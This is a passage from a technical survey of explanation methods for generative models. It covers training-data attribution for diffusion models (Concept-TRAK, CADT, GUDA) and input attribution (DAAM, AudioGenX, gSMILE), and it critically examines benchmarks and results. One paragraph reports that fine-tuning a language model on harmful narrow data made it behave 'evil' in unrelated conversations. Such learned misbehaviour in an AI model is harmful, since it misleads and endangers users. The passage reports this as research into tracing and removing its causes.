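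A training image scores highly if learning to reproduce it would change the parameters in much the same way as strengthening the concept would. To make the scores more stable, Park and colleagues replace the random noise with a deterministic procedure that runs the denoising steps backwards from the training image. They also scale the gradient at each step to length 1 so no noise level dominates.

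Like TRAK, the method compresses gradients by random projection. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that this step can add significant error, and that with too few projections TRAK may fail to identify influential examples. The paper's formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they may not apply directly to large image generators.

The method can trace a concept globally or locally. Global attribution averages over many generated images to identify training examples that shaped a concept in general, such as "dog". Local attribution starts from the noise that produced one image to identify examples behind the dog in that image. When the generated dog resembled a bulldog, local attribution returned dogs that looked like bulldogs.

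### Red triangles and smiling men with glasses

Park and colleagues first tested the method on a diffusion model trained on 10,000 images of blue triangles, blue circles and red circles. The model could also generate red triangles, which were not in its training data. For each generated image, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training images matched its shape and how many matched its colour. The table gives these counts as shares.

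| Method | Seen combinations, average | Red triangles, shape | Red triangles, colour | Red triangles, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| TRAK | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The other methods could not have averaged more than 0.50 on red triangles, because each gives only one ranking per generated image and no training image is both red and a triangle. Each listed image can therefore match the colour or the shape, but not both. DAS and D-TRAK reached this limit by listing only blue triangles. Concept-TRAK produces a separate list for each concept, so this limit does not apply to it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods were not designed for this task.

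The same limit applies to the test on CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 photographs of faces. The training set left out every smiling man with glasses, and the model then generated such faces. A training image could show at most two of the three attributes, so a single ranking could average at most two thirds. DAS reached that limit with 0.67, while Concept-TRAK scored 0.97. On combinations that the model had seen, DAS did slightly better, with 0.96 against 0.92, because a training face that resembles the whole generated face usually shares all its attributes.

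Whole-image methods do much better at global attribution. When Park and colleagues fixed one concept, varied everything else and averaged the gradients over 256 generated images, D-TRAK scored 1.00 on the shapes data and Concept-TRAK scored 0.95. On faces, Concept-TRAK, DAS and D-TRAK all scored 1.00. Concept-TRAK's advantage is therefore clearest when explaining one concept in one image.

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the test with red triangles on a model of a different design. D-TRAK found the right colour almost every time but the right shape in only 1% of cases, the opposite of the earlier result. So the concept that dominates a whole-image ranking depends on the model and data as well as the attribution method.

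CADT changes one part of the condition, such as the colour, and records how the model's internal activity changes at successive denoising steps. It then looks for training images with a similar pattern of changes. Among the ten highest-ranked images, 92% had the right shape and 94% the right colour. The CADT paper lists Concept-TRAK among the methods for comparison, but its results tables contain no score for it, so the two methods still haven't been compared directly.

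Zhang and colleagues examined Concept-TRAK separately, using 12 pairs of butterfly photographs. Concept-TRAK had given both photographs in each pair almost the same score for the same generated butterfly. The model's internal responses differed more between the two photographs (a median distance of 0.656) than between repeated runs on one photograph with different noise (0.451). The model can therefore behave differently during denoising on photographs with almost equal scores, although one would expect some difference between any two photographs.

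### Attribution by Customization

Researchers rarely know which training images taught a real text-to-image model a concept. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) therefore teach a model new concepts from known images. Their benchmark, Attribution by Customization, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on one or a few images, called exemplars, together with a new word, V\*. For example, after fine-tuning on a photograph of a particular cat, the model draws that cat from prompts such as "The V\* cat groomed itself meticulously". Given one of these generated images, a good attribution method should rank the exemplar above other training images. Each fine-tuning takes about six minutes, so they could make over 18,000 models and four million images. They call the exemplars a noisy ground truth, because the generated images also depend on everything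 the model learned earlier.

Park and colleagues used a modified version with 20 new words and 400 generated images. They measured how often the exemplars appeared in the top ten when mixed with 100,000 images from LAION, the kind of web data used to train Stable Diffusion. To find out which parts of Concept-TRAK mattered, they started with TRAK and added one change at a time on 48 samples:

| Version | Recall in the top ten |
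|---|---|
| TRAK with the ordinary denoising loss | 0.04 |
| With the concept loss | 0.261 |
| With the new loss for training images as well | 0.335 |
| With deterministic noise as well | 0.564 |
| With gradients scaled to length 1 as well | 0.955 |

The two new losses account for about a third of the total gain, and the last step adds more than both combined. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added, and Park and colleagues don't report how TRAK performs with only the last two. The table is therefore better evidence that the complete method works than that the losses are the main reason for its success.

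Their modification also weakens the benchmark as a test of influence. Wang and colleagues changed some of the model's parameters during fine-tuning, but Park and colleagues froze the model and learned only a vector for the new word. The exemplars affected the generated images through that vector, but they had no effect on the frozen parameters. A high rank for an exemplar therefore shows that Concept-TRAK can match a word to the images used to learn it, but not that it can estimate how an image changed the model during its original training.

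### Showing a concept and teaching it

The tests with shapes and faces count a training image as correct if it shows the concept. A simple program that searched for triangles would score perfectly on shape without using the diffusion model. A triangle image near the top of the list might also have had as little effect on the model as any single photograph had in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' large sets of faces.

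A model may also learn a concept from images that don't show it. Park and colleagues tested five kinds of big and small cats in Stable Diffusion, using a separate vision-language model to check whether the retrieved images showed the right animal. In local attribution, 92.5% of the top images for "cat" were correct, but only 18.8% of those for "jaguar" were. Some of the wrong images showed tigers and other similar animals. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to draw jaguars partly from images of these animals, in which case the test counted correct attributions as errors.

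The choice of candidate images also limits what a ranking can find. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on paintings in five styles and generated cats and dogs in those styles. Among the training images CADT ranked in its top ten, 89% had the right style but only 15% showed the right animal. One explanation they offer is that Stable Diffusion had already learned to draw cats and dogs before the fine-tuning. The images it learned from would then not be among the paintings, so no ranking of the paintings could find them.

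Removing training images and retraining the model would test influence more directly. Park and colleagues argue that the usual version, the linear datamodeling score, does not work for concepts. Computing it involves removing about half of the training data at a time. If 15,000 of 30,000 faces are smiling, a random half still contains about 7,500 smiling faces, enough for the model to learn smiling as well as before. A model may lose the ability to draw a concept only when very few examples of it remain, so the effects of removing examples don't add up as the score requires. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it often needs 64 or more models. Training even a minimally useful text-to-image model takes about eight GPU-days, so training 64 takes about 512.

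These are good reasons to avoid random halves, but they don't rule out retraining. For the small model of shapes, one could remove the images that Concept-TRAK ranks highest for "triangle", retrain, and check whether the new model draws worse triangles than one trained after removing the same number of random triangles. If the comparison removed random images instead, the simple program that searches for triangles would also pass the test.

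### Removing groups and retraining

In *GUDA*, which shares four authors with Concept-TRAK, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) retrained models without entire groups of images. They trained one diffusion model on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten more, each without a different class. For every generated image, they calculated how much the bound on its log-probability fell when each class was left out, and they took the class with the largest fall as the most influential.

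They then checked whether this was also the class that looked most like the generated image according to CLIP. The two agreed for only 66.2% of 2,048 images. They ran a similar test with 16 artistic styles, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion with and without each style, and the agreement was 33.8%. Visual similarity is therefore an unreliable guide to influence, even for whole groups.

GUDA avoids most of the retraining by copying the full model and making each copy forget one group. It picked the same top group as retraining for 72.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 45.6% of the images in artistic styles. On CIFAR-10 it took about two hours, compared with 208 hours for retraining. But someone has to define the groups first, and the score measures the effect on the whole image, so GUDA cannot separate Pikachu from the pencil lines, which Concept-TRAK tries to do.

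Zhang and colleagues also removed the paintings that CADT ranked highest and retrained. They report that this changed the resulting models more than removing random paintings did. They show the difference only in plots of the training process and the final models, so it's unclear whether the models lost the concept.

For language models, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested the effect on a concept itself. They represent the concept as a direction v in the model's internal activity, such as a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The influence formula then uses the gradient of the activity along v in place of the gradient of the loss on a test answer:

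$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \left(v \cdot a(x)\right)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here a(x) is the activity on a test prompt x, and z is a training example. One experiment tested Concept Influence on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on four data sets. Half of each data set was harmless and half was harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Fine-tuning on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The training examples were ranked by their influence on a direction for "evil", and the model was retrained without the highest-ranked ones. Another language model then rated how evil the retrained model's answers were. Removing the examples substantially lowered the ratings, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four data sets.

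Kowal and colleagues also tried a much faster method, which ranks training examples only by how strongly they activate the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method, and the faster methods they tested matched ordinary influence functions in many settings. In these data sets, the examples that showed the concept were often also the ones the model learned it from. They could establish this only by retraining the model.

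## How input attribution differs from explanations centred on the model

A user who gets a disappointing picture usually wants to know what in the prompt produced it and is not interested in the training images. Input attribution answers this question for a fixed output by assigning each part xᵢ of the input x, such as a word of the prompt, a number aᵢ that measures its contribution to that output.

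Some methods for classifiers, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, also require completeness, which means that the shares must add up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = f(x) - f(x_0)$$

Here f is a single number that describes the output, and x₀ is a baseline such as an empty prompt. For example, f could be the probability an image classifier assigns to a generated picture showing snow. If f is 0.9 for the prompt "snowy street" and 0.1 for an empty prompt, the scores of the two words must add up to 0.8. The three methods below are for generative models and drop this requirement. Their scores show which words matter more, but do not divide up a fixed total.

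### DAAM: credit from attention

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, proposed an early method for text-to-image models. DAAM, short for diffusion attentive attribution maps, uses the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion. At each position in the image, such a layer compares the position with every word of the prompt and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. With only three words, raw values of 2, 1 and 0 for "monkey", "hat" and "walking" would become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. DAAM enlarges all these weights to the size of the image and adds them up:

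$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t,i,h} \tilde F^{(i)}_{t,k,h}[x,y]$$

The sum covers every denoising step t, layer i and attention head h (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer). The result is a heat map for word k.

Tang and colleagues first considered two approaches that are more common. Gradients would have required a separate backward pass for every pixel at every step. Changing the input and comparing the results also worked badly, because even minor changes produced very different images.

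The maps were tested on 100 images generated from ordinary captions, with the objects outlined by hand. For 80 common kinds of object, the maps had an average intersection over union of 64.8% with the outlines, compared with 20.4% for marking the whole image. The maps locate objects well, but this is weak evidence that they explain the model, because CLIPSeg, a separate network that finds objects in pictures from a description, scored 78.6% without using anything from inside Stable Diffusion.

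A test with adjectives gives more evidence about cause. For the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. Tang and colleagues kept the layout fixed and changed the adjective to "metallic" and then to "wooden". The shed turned grey and then wooden along with the shovel, so the map had correctly indicated that the adjective affected more than the shovel.

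Later tools use the same weights more selectively. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) identifies the heads that respond most to a given visual concept, and *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the denoising steps separate so that users can compare them.

### AudioGenX: masking words in a sound generator

*AudioGenX* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains AudioGen, a model that turns text into a sequence of audio tokens (short coded pieces of sound). The researchers argue that attention weights alone are unreliable evidence of cause, because they don't show how the output would change if the input did. AudioGenX therefore changes the weights and measures the effect.

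For each audio token, a small network gives every word in the prompt a value m between 0 and 1. AudioGen's internal representation of the audio token is e when attention is unchanged. It becomes e_F when the attention to each word is multiplied by m, and e_CF when it is multiplied by 1 − m. The small network learns values that minimize

$$L = -\cos(e, e_F) + \cos(e, e_{CF}) + \alpha\|m\|_1 + \beta\|m\|_2$$

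The first term rewards keeping words that are enough to reproduce the sound. The second rewards finding words whose removal changes it, and the last two keep the mask values small. If m were 0.5 for every word, e_F and e_CF would be equal and the first two terms would cancel. If a mask gave cosines of 0.95 and 0.20, those terms would add up to −0.75. Averaging the mask values over all the audio tokens gives one score per word for the whole clip, and users can also average over a shorter interval.

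Input attribution explains one fixed output, so the same prompt can yield different scores for different outputs. Kang and colleagues generated two clips from a prompt that mentioned water and birds, but only one clip contained bird sounds. The word "birds" scored 0.54 for that clip and 0.14 for the other, while "water" scored 0.98 and 0.99.

The main experiment compared five-second clips generated from 1,000 captions with clips generated from the same captions using masked attention. A separate sound classifier measured how much the probability of each original clip's top label fell after masking. The fall should be small when the mask keeps the important words and large when it suppresses them.

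| Mask | Fall when keeping important words | Fall when suppressing them |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, same prompt again | 0.128 | – |
| Random values | 0.196 | 0.195 |
| AtMan (suppresses one word at a time) | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Grad-CAM-e (gradients of the last attention map) | 0.204 | 0.235 |
| AudioGenX | 0.132 | 0.405 |

The figure of 0.132 is close to the difference between two ordinary runs, so the words that AudioGenX keeps are nearly enough to reproduce the sound. But the comparison favours AudioGenX, because its training objective resembles the test and it pushes values towards 0 or 1. The other methods produce scores for ranking words, and these scores don't necessarily work as multipliers. A fairer test would remove the same number of top-ranked words for every method. Kang and colleagues write that AudioGenX has the smallest masks, but their results give its masks an average value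 of 0.455, compared with 0.406 for another version of Grad-CAM.

### gSMILE: dropping words and fitting a line

AudioGenX has to change calculations inside the model. Dehghani (2026), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, presents gSMILE, which needs only the model's outputs. The method works as follows:

1. Make many versions of the prompt by dropping different words, and run the model on each.
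2. Represent the outputs as vectors with a separate tool, and calculate the Wasserstein distance Δ between each new output and the original. This is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other.
3. Calculate a distance δ between each new prompt and the original, and give closer prompts a greater weight, w = exp(−(δ/σ)²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts Δ from the words that are present.

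The last step minimizes

$$\sum_{j} w_j\left(\theta_0 + \theta^{\top} z_j - \Delta_j\right)^2$$

where z_j contains a 1 for each word that prompt j keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. Suppose that dropping "snowy" from "snowy street" moves the picture by 0.6, dropping "street" moves it by 0.2, and dropping both moves it by 0.8. The fitted model is then Δ = 0.8 − 0.6 × snowy − 0.2 × street. The coefficients are negative because keeping a word brings the picture closer to the original, and their sizes make "snowy" three times as important as "street".

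Dehghani tested how well the linear model fits for the question "What is the meaning of life?" and a GPT model from OpenAI. With 32 versions of the prompt, it explained 71% of the variance in Δ. With 64, 128 and 256 versions, it explained 34%, 45% and 43%. Dehghani suggests that too many versions may dilute interpretability, but more likely the fit with 32 versions looked too good, because a model with seven adjustable numbers can partly fit chance variation in so few observations. The standard correction for this lowers 71% to 64% and 43% to 41%, so it accounts for only part of the gap. The question has six words and therefore only 64 possible versions, so the runs with 128 and 256 must have included repeats. In the largest run, adding up separate word effects explains less than half of how the answer changes, and a heat map over the question would not show this.

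Dehghani also checked whether the highest-scoring words were the right ones. On ten prompts, gSMILE had AUROCs of 0.84 for GPT and LLaMA, and 0.88 for Claude. But Dehghani decided which words counted as right, so the test measures agreement with a person's expectations. For one image editor, Diffusers-Inpaint, the AUROC was 0.44 or less, and Dehghani notes that this editor performed poorly. If an editor ignores its instructions, a faithful explanation should give the keywords low scores, and would therefore do badly on this test.

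### One prompt, several questions

Suppose an image generator draws men in 80 of 100 pictures for the prompt "a doctor". Input attribution assigns almost all the credit to the word "doctor", whether the picture shows a man or a woman. DAAM, which maps words to image regions, would probably map "doctor" to the figure in either case. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) uses DAAM to study gender bias from prompt to image, but a map of one picture can't explain a proportion across many.

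Input attribution becomes more useful if f is the share of men in 100 pictures. If "a person" gives 50 men and "a doctor" gives 80, replacing "person" with "doctor" raises the share by 30 percentage points. This locates the bias in the word, but leaves open why the word has this effect. The model-centred methods look into different parts of that question:

- PXGen's sorting would use photographs of male and female doctors as anchors and ask whether the model encodes and reproduces one set better. A difference would suggest that the model handles women doctors less well, but wouldn't show how often it draws them.
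- Grouping the training data would ask what the model treats as belonging together. A typicality score might pick out stethoscopes and white coats as the distinctive details of "doctor" photographs, or it might also pick out ties and beards.
- Influence methods would ask which training photographs, if left out, would change the share of men. The answer could include photographs of men in offices that show no doctor at all.
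- Concept methods would ask whether the model's internal activity contains a feature for "man" that becomes active on the prompt "a doctor", and whether turning it off changes the share.

Attribution to concepts falls between the two approaches. Yeh and colleagues point out that any attribution method can treat concepts as its inputs and assign credit to them instead of to words or pixels. They describe TCAV, a score for classifiers. It is the share of a class's training examples whose score for that class rises when the network's internal activity is moved slightly towards a concept. One could adapt this to a generator by moving its activity slightly towards "doctor" in 100 runs and counting how often a separate classifier's score for "man" rises. A count of 90 would mean little unless it were compared with counts for random directions, a control that TCAV includes.

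Each answer suggests a different remedy. Input attribution suggests a new prompt, such as "a woman doctor". Influence suggests changing the training data, and a concept feature suggests steering the model. The answers can also point to different sources of the problem. If half of the training photographs captioned "doctor" show women, the imbalance must come from elsewhere, perhaps from other photographs or the text encoder.

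Kang and colleagues asked AudioGen for rain "without thunder" and got thunder. AudioGenX gave "without" a lower score than "thunder", which shows that the word had less influence on the output but doesn't explain why. Kang and colleagues suggest a possible cause in the data, having found few negated captions in AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sounds. This is only a hypothesis, which one could test by adding such captions and retraining the model.

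### When there is no prompt

If a face generator takes no prompt and its only input is a code drawn from N(0, I), there are no words to remove to test their effect on the output. One can still calculate how much each number in the code contributes, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Suppose the code has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the brightness of the picture equals z₁. For the code (3, 0), the first number gets all the credit for a brightness of 3. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same code becomes (2.12, 2.12), and brightness becomes the sum of the two new numbers divided by √2, which is still 3. Each number now gets a credit of 1.5. N(0, I) has the same shape in every direction, so the rotated generator draws the same pictures with the same probabilities. Neither set of credits is therefore more correct than the other.

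The starting noise of a diffusion model is laid out like an image, so crediting a region of noise might indicate a location, but it would not explain why a generated face has a beard. Model-centred methods avoid this difficulty because they can study the generator through its training photographs or its internal features. If a direction in the latent code turns out to control beards, input attribution can credit that direction, but finding it is already a concept explanation.

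### Two models with the same answers

Two image generators could produce the same picture for every combination of prompt and starting noise, even if one learned from photographs and the other learned to copy the first one's pictures. gSMILE uses only prompts and outputs, so it would score each word the same for both models. Any method that works only by changing the prompt would also give identical results for both, however many prompts it tries.

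The data explanations differ completely, because the first model's proponents are photographs and the second model's are generated pictures. A photographer could not find out by testing prompts whether a company had trained directly on her work. Explanations that use a model's internals, such as DAAM maps and concept features, could differ between the two models, because different calculations can lead to the same picture, but they could also be the same.

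Perfect copies of this kind don't exist, but two denoising networks trained by Kadkhodaie and colleagues come close. They learned from separate sets of faces and generated nearly identical faces. Identical attribution scores are correct for a user who wants to improve a prompt, because the same edit has the same effect on both models, but they are a limitation for questions about training.

### Objections to input attribution

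In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether maps of important pixels depend on what an image classifier has learned. They replaced the classifier's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, produced much the same map even when the higher layers were random. Their maps mostly traced edges in the picture, so they looked convincing without explaining the classifier's decision. The researchers also compared maps from a classifier trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

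Critics have questioned how much these checks prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some of the failures come from the choice of tasks. If a picture contains only one object on a plain background, any map may have nothing else to highlight. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) points out that randomizing the top layers leaves the strong signals from lower layers largely in place, so even a good explanation may change only a little.

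Kang and colleagues ran a check of this kind by giving AudioGen's decoder random parameters. For a prompt about typing and mouse clicks, AudioGenX's scores became almost equal, between 0.20 and 0.27. They conclude that its explanations are reliable. However, the other methods' scores also became fairly similar, so the check doesn't separate AudioGenX from methods that did much worse in the main experiment. One of these methods, by Chefer and colleagues, still ranked the words in a plausible order, with its highest scores, 0.96, for "typing", "keyboard" and "clicking" and its lowest, 0.82, for "A". This may be because the text encoder kept its trained parameters, but with only one prompt, it could also be chance.

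Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) raise a more general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider methods that are complete, as defined above, and linear, meaning that the credits for the sum of two models equal the sum of the credits for each model. They prove that for models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model would behave if the input changed.

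Credits can lose this information. Suppose the prompt "snowy winter" produces one unit of snow and an empty prompt produces none. Each word alone produces 0.5 units in one model, while either word alone produces the full unit in another. SHAP averages a word's effect over every order of adding the words, so both words get a credit of 0.5 in both models. But deleting "snowy" halves the snow in the first model and changes nothing in the second.

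The theorems don't directly cover DAAM, AudioGenX or gSMILE, because these methods don't require completeness, but that isn't evidence that their scores predict behaviour any better. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. This is often practical for short prompts. Running the model on all 64 versions of a six-word question, with each word either kept or deleted, shows the effect of every possible deletion, apart from random variation, without reducing the results to six scores.

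### What input attribution does better

Input attribution explains a single output, which most model-centred methods don't attempt. Influence methods can start from one picture, but they give the user a list of training images rather than something to change in the prompt. Users can test an attribution directly. If most of the attribution for a snowy scene goes to the word "snowy", they can delete the word and see whether the snow disappears. With an image generator, the test needs the same starting noise before and after the deletion, and preferably several different starts, because Tang and colleagues found large random changes.

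Explanations can help with corrections too. From 100 prompts, Kang and colleagues picked 30 whose AudioGen clips differed from real recordings, then used AudioGenX to decide which words to strengthen or weaken. The Fréchet audio distance, the audio counterpart of FID, fell from 16.85 to 2.68. They report no comparison with people who adjusted the words after only listening to the clips, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

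Methods that only change the prompt don't need the model's parameters or training data, so customers can use them on a commercial model. But with 60 versions of a prompt, gSMILE took 171 seconds on GPT and 1,208 seconds on the image editor InstructPix2Pix. LIME, the simpler method on which gSMILE builds, took 157 and 1,013 seconds, so most of the time goes into running the model.

The costs below come from the examples in this and earlier sections, on different models and hardware, so they indicate only the rough scale.

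| Kind of explanation | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Available test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution by changing the prompt (gSMILE) | Which words produced this output? | Prompts and outputs | Dozens of model runs, or about 3 to 20 minutes | Edit the prompt and run the model again |
| Input attribution from internals (DAAM, AudioGenX) | Which words produced this region or interval? | Attention weights, and for AudioGenX the ability to change them | About a minute per clip for AudioGenX | Mask or edit words; randomize the model's parameters |
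| Sorting examples (PXGen) | Which examples does the model encode and reproduce well? | The encoder's outputs and the reconstructions | One pass per example for a VAE | Compare with simple controls, such as images with equal ink; retrain on the selected examples |
| Influence | Which training examples changed this output? | Training data and usually gradients | From milliseconds after preparation (TIDE) to about an hour per image (DAS) | Remove the examples and retrain |
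| Grouping training data | Which examples does the model treat alike? | Training data, with gradients or denoising errors | At least one gradient or several denoising passes per example | Repeat with an untrained model or one trained on other data |
| Concepts | What does the model represent internally, and what does it do with it? | Internal activity and the ability to change it | Often millions of recorded activity vectors and a further network to train | Predict activity on new examples; add or remove the concept |
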